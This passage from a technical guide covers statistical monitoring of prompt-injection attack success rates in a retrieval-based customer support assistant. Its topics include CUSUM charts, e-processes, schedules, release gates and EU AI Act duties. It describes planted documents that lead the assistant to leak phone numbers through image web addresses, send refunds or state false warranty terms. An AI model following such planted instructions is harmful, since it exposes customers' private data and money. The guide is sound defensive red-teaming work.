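5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 5.

| Week | Successes out of 200 | Week's score | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | −3.34 | 0 |
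| 2 | 18 | +2.64 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 14 | −0.35 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 17 | +1.89 | 4.18 |
| 5 | 16 | +1.14 | 5.32 |

The company gets an alarm in week 5, after several moderately high results. If only 10 attacks had succeeded in week 3, the total would have returned to zero, and the 18 successes in week 2 would have had no further effect.

*Debate* explains, in an account of surgical monitoring, that resetting the total to zero lets the chart detect a deterioration quickly even after a good period. Without the reset, ten weeks with 10 successes each would bring the total to about −33. If the rate then doubled to 10%, the total would take about ten weeks to reach the threshold. With the reset, it would usually take only two.

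A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes how to balance the two using the average number of observations before an alarm, with and without a real change. For a threshold of *h*, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ updates. With weekly updates, a threshold of 5 gives an average of at least 148 weeks if the replies are independent and the baseline is correct.

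The company should average several runs before it sets the baseline. If 5% came from one lucky test and the true rate had always been 7%, the chart would give a false alarm every few months. Because the chart is set to detect a doubling quickly, it could miss a real increase from 5% to 6% for years.

Hospitals also adjust the scores for each patient's risk, and the company could adjust them for each probe's baseline success rate. If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of success, a success scores +0.36 for a probe that worked 40% of the time at baseline and +0.68 for one that worked 1% of the time, because the latter success is more surprising. The adjustment requires enough earlier runs to estimate a rate for every probe.

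The same kind of chart can monitor the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using one to track how often clinicians disagree with a model that judges medical AI systems.

### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if the company uses it for long enough, and sometimes the company needs a stronger guarantee. Suppose it installs a new reranker and wants to check every week whether the attack success rate has risen above 5%, stopping as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary *p*-value isn't valid if the company keeps checking until it gets a low one.

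A test called an e-process solves this with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate is above 5%. Every successful attack multiplies the money by 2, and every failed attack multiplies it by 0.947. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 0.947 \approx 1$$

so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. In 1939, the mathematician Jean Ville proved that, in a fair or unfavourable game of this kind, the chance of ever reaching $1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the company raises an alarm if the gambler reaches $20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however often it checks and whenever it stops.

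Li uses a more general form of this bet to monitor a judge. Adapted to attacks, the money after *n* results is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big[1 + \lambda_i\,(y_i - 0.05)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 20. The gambler can change the bet using earlier results but has to fix it before seeing the next one. A constant bet of about 1.05 gives the multipliers above. Because some probes are easier than others, the company should check the total only after a complete weekly run.

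With the five results from the CUSUM example, the gambler would have $0.04 after week 1, then $0.49, $0.35, $2.30 and $7.20, which would not yet raise an alarm. Another 16 successes in week 6 would bring the total to about $22 and raise the alarm, a week later than the CUSUM chart did.

A constant bet works badly after a long quiet period because the gambler has lost almost everything. Li's method reduces this problem by adjusting the bets to earlier results. An e-detector is another solution. It starts a new bet at regular intervals and combines the results of all the bets. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites e-detectors as a way to find when a change occurred.

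*Adaptive auditing* also notes that such tests can remain valid when testers choose each new case based on earlier results. That doesn't let the company replace its probes with stronger attacks halfway through, because the 5% limit is an average over the 200 probes, and a stronger set could exceed it without any change in the assistant.

The guarantee also depends on whether the company chooses the 5% rate or estimates it from data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a related test whose guarantee is weaker when the normal pattern has to be estimated. A company that sets 5% as the highest rate it will accept has nothing to estimate, but if 5% is an estimate of the launch rate, an error in that estimate can cause false alarms.

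In Li's experiments, the e-process gave false alarms in 3% of runs with an unchanged judge. A method closely related to CUSUM gave false alarms in 8% of runs on one dataset and 3% on the other. When Li switched to a slightly more lenient judge, the e-process detected the change in 97% and 83% of runs on the two datasets, while the CUSUM-like method detected it in only 8% and 40%. This is only one study, and it tested judges rather than attacks. A chart tuned to the actual size of the change might also have done better.

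The methods suit different situations:

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Two planned tests with the same probes | Paired comparison |
| A few planned tests a year | Paired comparisons with the 5% divided among them |
| Weekly monitoring for a rise that could come at any time | CUSUM chart, or an e-detector |
| One question after a release, with frequent checks | E-process |

If people can judge only some of the replies, the company could combine their judgments with a model's. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that this raised alarms sooner in its experiments, especially when the model's judgments were accurate.

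### Finding what changed

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a deployed system can drift through changes in its prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback or safety policy. The company can narrow down the cause by keeping frozen copies of the documents, software and attack set from launch and testing them in combination with the current versions.

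The table shows hypothetical results. Each number is how many of 200 probes succeeded, and "system" means all the software, including the language model and its instructions.

| Attack set | Launch documents, launch system | Current documents, launch system | Launch documents, current system | Current documents, current system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Launch attacks | 10 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| Current attacks | 22 | 23 | 36 | 38 |

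The launch attacks succeed 10 times against the launch version of the assistant and 18 times against today's version. Changing only the software adds seven successes and changing only the documents adds one, so the software is the likely cause of the increase. A company that instead compared the launch result with today's result for the current attacks (38) might conclude that its assistant had become almost four times as easy to attack, but that comparison also reflects the change in attacks.

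The current attacks are also stronger, succeeding 22 times against the launch version, compared with 10 for the launch attacks. The change in the system adds 14 or 15 successes with the current attacks but only seven with the launch attacks, so there is no single correct way to divide the total rise of 28 between the attackers and the software.

If the embedding model has changed, the engineers need to re-embed the launch documents with the new model before testing them on the current system. Otherwise, the search would compare vectors from two different models.

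The next step is to change one part of the system at a time, such as the reranker or the standing instructions. Checking the counts at each stage can save work, because if the same planted documents reach the model in both versions, the search is probably not the cause. Engineers can also give both language models the same saved chunks, as Dahal and Xiong did when they compared defences.

Sometimes no single change is responsible. Suppose the four results for the launch attacks were 10, 10, 10 and 18. Neither the current documents nor the current system causes a rise alone, but the two together do. This could happen if staff deleted an old page about warranties and an engineer told the model to prefer recent information. The combined effect, called an interaction, is

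$$18 - 10 - 10 + 10 = 8$$

Undoing either change would bring the count back to 10. But an interaction combines four uncertain counts, so its standard error is roughly 1.4 times that of a difference between two of them.

The company should rerun every combination, including the current version, on the same day. If it reuses the result that raised the alarm, it will probably overstate the rise, because a result that is high partly by luck is more likely to raise an alarm. Zahran and colleagues found something similar with 786 jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded against a small Llama model with one date in its instructions. All 786 succeeded again under identical settings, but between 15% and 32% failed when the researchers changed only the date to another plausible one. All the combinations should therefore use the same date in the model's instructions, and the same judge.

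The company can't keep a frozen copy working forever. It may lose access to the old language model or have to delete customers' tickets from the old index. It should save a new copy at each quarterly test so that it can at least compare the current version with a recent one.

### Changing the probes without breaking the series

When the company replaces its fixed set, it should give the new one a version number and run both sets on the same system for at least one test. Suppose the attack success rate on version 1 was 12% in January and 8% in December, while the rate on version 2 was 14% on the same day in December and 9% the following March. Plotting each version as its own line would show that the rate fell on both sets, whereas a single line through all four results would show a sharp rise in December that never happened.

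Multiplying the old results by 14/8, or 1.75, would join the lines but could introduce a larger error than the change the company wants to measure. If each set has 100 independent probes with one reply to each, the 95% interval for that ratio is roughly 0.8 to 4.0. Even a precise ratio would apply only on the day of the overlap, because a later defence might block most of the old attacks but few of the new ones.

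Running both versions for two or three tests makes the link more reliable. The company can also keep half of the old probes in the new set and compare results on those alone over a longer period. If the engineers have tuned the defences to the old probes, though, neither method will show how much safer the assistant has become from other attacks.

A change in how testers run attempts or judge answers is also a reason to start a new line. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. When testers repeated unchanged requests many times, the success rate was 100% if they checked only for refusal phrases and 50% if a language model evaluated the answers. Neither difference shows a change in the system under test. By Chouldechova and colleagues' standard, rates measured in such different ways don't belong on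 one line.

The tool *raginject* enforces part of this rule. When a user compares a run with a saved baseline, the tool lists which attacks newly succeeded and which newly failed. If the baseline used a different set of attacks or a different mode, it stops with an error before sending any questions. A different software version or target produces only a warning, since the user may have changed it on purpose. According to the documentation, users who supply their own questions must also keep those the same.

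Users can make the test fail if the share of blocked attacks drops by more than a chosen margin. The documentation uses a margin of 0.02 as an example. With the 52 built-in attacks, the test would still pass if one more attack succeeded but fail if two more did. The documentation describes variation of about 0.02 between runs as normal, based on string matching with the model's temperature at zero. Nobody has measured the variation with a model as the judge.

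A margin of 0.02 is useful for deciding when to look at the results, but it isn't a test of statistical significance. If two attacks newly succeed and none newly fail, the exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.5.

The check can also miss a rise in successful attacks, because the score leaves out unretrieved documents. If one run blocks 8 of 19 retrieved documents (a score of 0.42) and the next blocks 15 of 30 (0.50), the score improves even though successful attacks rise from 11 to 15. The company should also compare the end-to-end counts.

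### What to record and plot

The company can make these comparisons only if it saves enough detail at the time of each run. The record of each run should include the following.

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Run | Date and time, the reason for the test, and any interruptions |
| Probes | Version of the set, the exact text of every document and question, the success rules, and each probe's family |
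| Index | Name of the snapshot, number of documents and chunks, and sources added or removed since the last run |
| System | Versions and settings of every component, and the full text sent to the model |
| Attempts | Number of replies per probe, and whether testers revised the document between them |
| Judge | Version, instructions and estimated error rates |
| Results | Every reply with its retrieved chunks, tool log and verdict |
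| Exclusions | Probes and replies left out, with the reason for each |
| Analysis | Successes and attempts, the method for the interval, the planned comparison, and the current CUSUM total |

Saving the full text sent to the model matters because software may automatically add to it, such as by inserting the date. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation tools and found that none of them fixed the date by default or recorded it in the results. If the company rents its model, the supplier may insert a date that the company can't see, in which case the company can record only when it ran each test.

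The main chart should show the end-to-end attack success rate for the fixed set, with an interval around each point and the counts below it. The vertical axis should start at zero and keep the same scale across reports. A line should stop where a version of the probe set ends, and a missed test should leave a gap. Vertical markers can show when engineers changed the model, the reranker or the sources of documents. The other pools need their own charts.

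The rate may have changed even if two intervals overlap. The intervals for 10 and 18 successes overlap from 5.8% to 9.0%, yet the paired test gave fairly good evidence of a rise. A second chart should therefore show the change from the baseline on the same probes, with its own interval. A third can show the CUSUM total and its threshold.

The caption should give the change in counts, such as "from 10 of 200 to 18 of 200". "Successful attacks rose by 80%" and "the attack success rate rose by four percentage points" are also accurate descriptions of the weekly check, but they don't show that the change is only eight more successful attacks.

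## Scheduling tests and responding to a rise

The appliance company now has a long test before launch, a full test every quarter and a check of 200 probes every week. It still has to decide how much to spend on each, when to run extra tests, and what to do when a test finds a problem.

### Before launch and after

Nobody is using the assistant before launch, so if testers find a ticket that makes it send refunds to strangers, the company can postpone the launch and no customer loses anything. Testers can also try dangerous scenarios in isolation. For example, they can connect a copy of the assistant to a fake payment system with invented customers and spend three weeks trying to steal from it.

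Engineers can also change the design more easily at this stage. A filter for the refund ticket stops one attack, while requiring an employee to approve every refund limits the damage from all such tickets, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A company could reasonably decide to spend nearly all its testing budget before launch, because a well-designed assistant can limit the harm when its model is sometimes misled.

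Designs also change. A year after launch, a manager may exempt refunds under $20 from approval because staff can't keep up, and the launch testers never tried that version. An approval step also doesn't prevent a false claim about a warranty, which the assistant can make without using a tool.

Recurring tests matter most for changes that happen without a release, such as a supplier's edit to a page or an overnight update to a rented language model. The engineers do not approve these changes and cannot block them. Only a test on the current index can show that an old attack has started working.

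Recurring tests have weaknesses, though. The weekly check will usually miss a small rise in the attack success rate. Engineers may tune the assistant to the probes they see every week, and the tests are an ongoing expense. Probes also show only whether a hostile document would work, not whether one is already in the index.

The company can reduce the tuning problem by sealing half of the fixed attack set and writing new attacks each quarter. The weekly check can be shallow if the company uses it to decide when a deeper test is needed. It can't replace the launch test, because a team with an hour a week won't find the flaws that specialists find in three weeks.

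The launch test should therefore look for design flaws and set the baseline in separate stages. Testers first attack the assistant in any way they like while engineers correct the flaws this exposes. Once the corrections are finished, the testers run the fixed test set on the version that will launch, using the same procedure as later tests. If they measured the baseline before the last corrections, the first recurring test would show an improvement that customers never experienced.

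### Tests after a change

The company knows about many risky changes in advance, so it can test them on the shadow index before customers are affected.

| Event | Test |
|---|---|
| New source of documents | Plant probes through that source, such as a product review, before the assistant can search it |
| New language model or standing instructions | Run the fixed set and that quarter's new attacks, and also hand the planted text straight to the model |
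| New chunk size, embedding model or reranker | Run the fixed set and compare how many planted documents reach the model |
| Large deletion of old documents | Run the probes on the same subjects as the deleted pages |
| New tool, or fewer limits on an existing one | Repeat the launch test for everything the tool can do |
| Published attack or reported incident | Build a replay, within a day if the attack could leak data or move money |

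Regularly scheduled tests catch changes that nobody announces. They also catch gradual changes, such as six months of new tickets, where no single day's additions would justify a test.

The two kinds of trigger work well together because testing before a change leaves fewer problems for the weekly check to find. For example, if any test has a 50% chance of catching a given problem, testing a new reranker before switching to it keeps half of the problems it causes from reaching customers.

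### How long a problem lasts

Suppose the company runs a test every *T* days and a problem begins at a random moment between two runs. The next run is *T*/2 days away on average. If each run detects the problem with probability *d*, the company needs 1/*d* runs on average, and each run after the first adds *T* days. The mean delay is

$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{d} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

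If each test has a 0.5 chance of detecting a rise (*d* = 0.5), detection takes 10.5 days on average with weekly tests, 1.5 days with daily tests and about 137 days with quarterly tests.

The formula assumes that the problem continues until a test detects it, that every run has the same independent chance of detecting it, and that results arrive immediately. The independence assumption is the weakest. If the same probes run against a system that hasn't changed since yesterday, today's results will mostly match yesterday's. In the extreme case, the probes always catch half of all problems and never catch the rest. Daily testing then finds the first half after half a day on average, instead of three and a half days with weekly testing, but the company would need different probes to find the others.

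Daily tests also give more false alarms. At the 5% level, the company would expect about 18 a year from daily tests and fewer than three from weekly ones. To match the weekly figure, daily tests would need a threshold of about 0.7%, which would reduce *d* from 0.5 to roughly 0.2. Their mean delay would then rise from 1.5 days to 4.5, which is still less than half the weekly delay.

### What the schedules cost

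These figures are illustrative, since prices vary widely. Suppose each probe costs three cents in model fees, which covers the reply, the control question and the judge. A run of 200 probes then costs $6, plus $60 for an employee to spend an hour reading the successful attacks and confirming that the planted documents are gone.

| Schedule | Runs a year | Model fees | Staff | Total | Mean delay at *d* = 0.5 |
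|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekly | 52 | $312 | $3,120 | $3,432 | 10.5 days |
| Daily | 365 | $2,190 | $21,900 | $24,090 | 1.5 days |

Both schedules also need a shadow index, which the table leaves out. With 20 test accounts and 15 minutes per probe, a run takes about two and a half hours, so a daily test is feasible.

Daily testing costs about $20,700 more a year and finds each problem nine days sooner. If two problems arise in a year, the company pays around $1,150 for each day it saves. That is poor value if the problem is a wrong delivery date, but it may be worthwhile if an attacker could be collecting customers' addresses during those nine days.

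Most of the extra money pays for people, so the company can save much of it by running only some of the probes daily. It could run 20 probes every day for data leaks and unauthorised refunds, which software can detect by checking for a canary or a tool call, and ask an employee to look only when one succeeds. The model fees for these daily probes would be $219 a year. The other probes could stay on the weekly schedule.

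The full tests cost far more than the weekly checks. If three people spend three weeks on the launch test at the same hourly rate, it costs $21,600. A quarterly test with ten days of staff time costs about $4,900. Over three years, the quarterly tests and weekly checks together cost about $69,000, more than three times as much as the launch test.

### Release gates and alarms

A release gate is a rule, set in advance, for when a test result stops a new version from going live. An alarm level is the equivalent for a version that customers already use. Both should depend on how much harm the attack does.

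| Severity | Example | Before a release | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The assistant leaks private data or sends money | One confirmed success blocks the release | One confirmed success starts a response at once, and staff switch off the affected feature |
| Serious | The assistant states a false warranty term | Block the release unless the test rules out a rise of more than five points since launch | Investigate within one working day of a statistical alarm, or of any success that real customers could encounter |
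| Minor | A planted ticket changes the assistant's tone | Release, but give someone a date for fixing it | Review it at the next weekly meeting |

Another company could reasonably pick different levels. The wording of the rule for serious attacks matters more than the five points. A rule that blocked a release only if the test found a statistically significant rise would reward companies for running small tests, because a test with few probes seldom finds a significant difference.

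With the quarterly test's 100 fixed probes, the standard error of a change is about 1.7 points. If the observed rate doesn't change, the upper end of the 95% interval is a rise of 3.3 points, so the new version passes. If the rate rises by two points, the upper end is 5.3 and the version fails. With only 25 probes, the standard error would be about 3.4 points, and the version would fail even with no observed change, because the test would be too small to rule out a serious rise. The company would then have to run more probes before the release.

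As with the weekly checks, the company should compare each release with the launch baseline rather than the previous release, or it could miss a slow rise. It may also want an absolute limit on the success rate, since 12% at launch could already be too high for some attacks. If a manager overrides a gate, the company should record the manager's name, the reason and the date the exception ends.

### Why one leak can be enough

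Suppose 40 probes try to make the assistant leak data. None succeeds in March and one succeeds in June. This is almost no evidence that the average success rate has changed, and the exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 1.

The company should still act, because it has a ticket that gets private data out of the assistant, which shows that the attack is possible whatever the average is. An attacker who finds the same method can use it again, and the company can't take back a leaked address the way it can correct a wrong delivery date. If the ticket works in one reply out of five, and 500 customers a month ask questions that retrieve it, it could cause about 100 leaks a month.

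The weakness behind the leak may have been there at launch, because a true attack success rate as high as 7% could still have produced no successes in 40 independent probes. The leak therefore doesn't show that the assistant has become less safe since March. For the same reason, passing the critical gate doesn't prove that a release is safe, and refunds still need an approval step.

A rise in a minor attack can wait for the next weekly check. If blocked answers go from 2 of 40 to 4 of 40, that check will help show whether anything has changed, and a week's delay will do little harm. Even for a leak, someone should first check the judge's verdict, which takes minutes, and staff can switch off a feature in the meantime.

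### A response, step by step

On Monday, engineers re-split the support assistant's index into smaller chunks. On Tuesday morning, one of the 20 daily probes succeeds for the first time. The probe's planted ticket tells the assistant to put a customer's phone number into an image's web address, and the assistant does so with an invented customer's number.

1. **Reproduce it.** An engineer turns off images in the live assistant's replies as a precaution. A colleague reads the saved reply, confirms the leak and repeats the probe 20 times on the shadow index. It succeeds six times. Without the planted ticket, it never succeeds.

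2. **Find the stage that failed.** The team saves a copy of the current system before changing anything else. The search log shows that the ticket's best chunk used to rank twelfth, so the model never received it. Since Monday it has ranked second. When the team gives the ticket straight to the model, the attack works about 30% of the time, and last month's version of the model gives the same result. The model was always vulnerable, and the smaller chunks exposed it.

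3. **Look for real documents of the same kind.** Searching for the exact words of the probe would miss an attacker who chose different ones. The team therefore looks for tickets that contain outside image addresses, tickets with vectors close to the probe's, and past replies that contained an outside image. It excludes its own planted documents by checking the register. The search finds 41 tickets. In 39 of them, customers have only linked to photos of broken kettles, but the other two contain instructions to the assistant. According to the log, one of those two reached the model in three conversations. None of the three replies contains an outside image address, and the team reads each reply in full to check for other harm.

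4. **Quarantine them.** The team takes both tickets out of the production and shadow indexes, stops the import software from restoring them, and clears any cached answers or memory notes that came from them. It keeps a sealed copy of each ticket with the sender's details, because investigators may need it, and checks what else the same senders have submitted. Lower-ranked documents can now move up, so the team repeats the searches that had returned these two.

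5. **Fix the cause.** Going back to larger chunks would hide this ticket again, but an attacker could get a shorter one into the top five. A filter for the ticket's wording would be just as easy to avoid. The team instead makes the software remove outside addresses from images and links in every reply, which blocks this route whatever the ticket contains. Google also uses quick configuration changes of this kind while slower retraining continues, as Gavish describes, and OpenAI similarly combines retraining with safeguards outside the model. The model still follows the planted instruction, so the engineers also start work on that.

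6. **Retest with attacks the engineers haven't seen.** The testers run 12 held-back attacks from different families, and all of them fail. This is encouraging, but zero successes in 12 still leaves an upper bound of about 22%. The testers therefore also try to get an outside address past the new software directly, with unusual spellings and formats, and revise their attempts when they fail.

7. **Check ordinary answers.** The team asks 200 normal questions with no planted documents. The new software has removed the descaling diagrams from the company's own help pages, so the engineers allow images from the company's own server and repeat steps 6 and 7. Only then do they turn images back on for customers.

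8. **Add a replay.** The original probe stays in the daily check. The testers rebuild the two real tickets with canaries and add them to the replays. The fixed set doesn't change until its planned date.

Finally, the team records when the problem began, when a test found it, when staff contained it and when they fixed it. Detection took less than a day here, but the team should also ask why nobody ran the fixed set on the smaller chunks before Monday. The schedule required that test, and it would probably have caught the problem before any customer was at risk.

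When the average rises, the team should check that the judge, the probes and the number of errors are the same as before, before looking for a failing stage. If the rise is real, the team can follow the same steps with the probes that newly succeeded.

### Probe results and real attacks

In step 3, the company found two real attacks. It may want to plot the number of real attacks it detects each month next to the attack success rate, but the two can easily move in opposite directions. The table shows a hypothetical year.

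| | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real hostile documents submitted | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Real hostile documents detected | 50 | 150 | 20 |
| ASR of the probes | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| Real attacks that succeed, if they work as often as the probes | 12 | 18 | 18 |

In the summer, the engineers improve the assistant and its ASR halves. But three times as many people attack it, so detected attacks triple and successful attacks still increase. In the autumn, the attackers change their wording and the detector misses most of their documents. The ASR triples, but detections fall by 87% from the summer, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

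The company can see only the two middle rows. It can roughly estimate the first row by checking how many of its own probes the detector flags. If the detector flags 40 of 200 planted documents in the autumn, or 20%, then the 20 real hostile tickets it found suggest a total of about 100. The estimate depends on how closely the probes resemble real attacks. If the probes are harder to spot than the average hostile ticket, the true total is lower. The calculation also assumes that people have removed the detector's false alarms.

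The last row is even less certain, because most real attacks are much cruder than a well-made probe. The company should therefore keep detections and the ASR on separate charts. A rise in detections may be a reason to test sooner or add staff who can read suspicious tickets, while a rise in the ASR is a reason to look for a fault in the assistant, even in a month with no detected attacks.

### What official guidance and law require

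In the United States, the main official guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as NIST AI 600-1, is a companion to the agency's general framework that covers generative AI. Its "suggested actions" mainly address governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. A customer could still make these actions a condition of a contract.

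NIST has since reported on monitoring AI systems after deployment, drawing on three workshops and a literature review (NIST, 2026). The report lists gaps and open questions, including repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. It does not provide a schedule for testing retrieval indexes.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, also gives advice rather than rules. The 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications recommends regular penetration testing against prompt injection and regular audits of the knowledge base for poisoned data. This is close to the programme described here, but OWASP lets the company decide how often to run these checks and what attack success rate is acceptable.

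The relevant legal duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. An assistant that answers questions about kettles is very unlikely to be one. The Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk, so the hidden text in résumés could matter to a provider with these duties.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting their weaknesses. The article uses the term data poisoning for training data, so a planted document in a retrieval index fits better under inputs designed to make a model err, or under the general duty to resist outsiders. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and no testing interval.

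Article 72 covers monitoring after a system goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, contains the current version. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15. They need a written plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Repeated probes would be a sensible part of the plan for a system that searches outside documents, but the article doesn't name red teaming, so a provider could argue for another method.

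In July 2026, the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, postponed Article 15 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those for lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

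It is less clear when Article 72 applies. The regulation didn't postpone the chapter it is in, so it formally applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, were postponed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, interprets the change as bringing the monitoring duty into force in August 2026 for one group of Annex I products. Providers of these products should take legal advice rather than assume they have until 2028.

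The Act's high-risk rules will generally apply to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider that plans to replace its language model or rebuild its index in 2028 should find out beforehand whether that would count as a significant change.

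Article 73 could also affect the order of steps in a response. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must report it within 15 days, or sooner in some cases, such as 10 days if someone has died. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Copying the system before quarantining documents or changing the software helps preserve evidence, but may not be enough to satisfy the rule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission's final guidance on these reports, originally due in August 2025, had not appeared after the July amendments.
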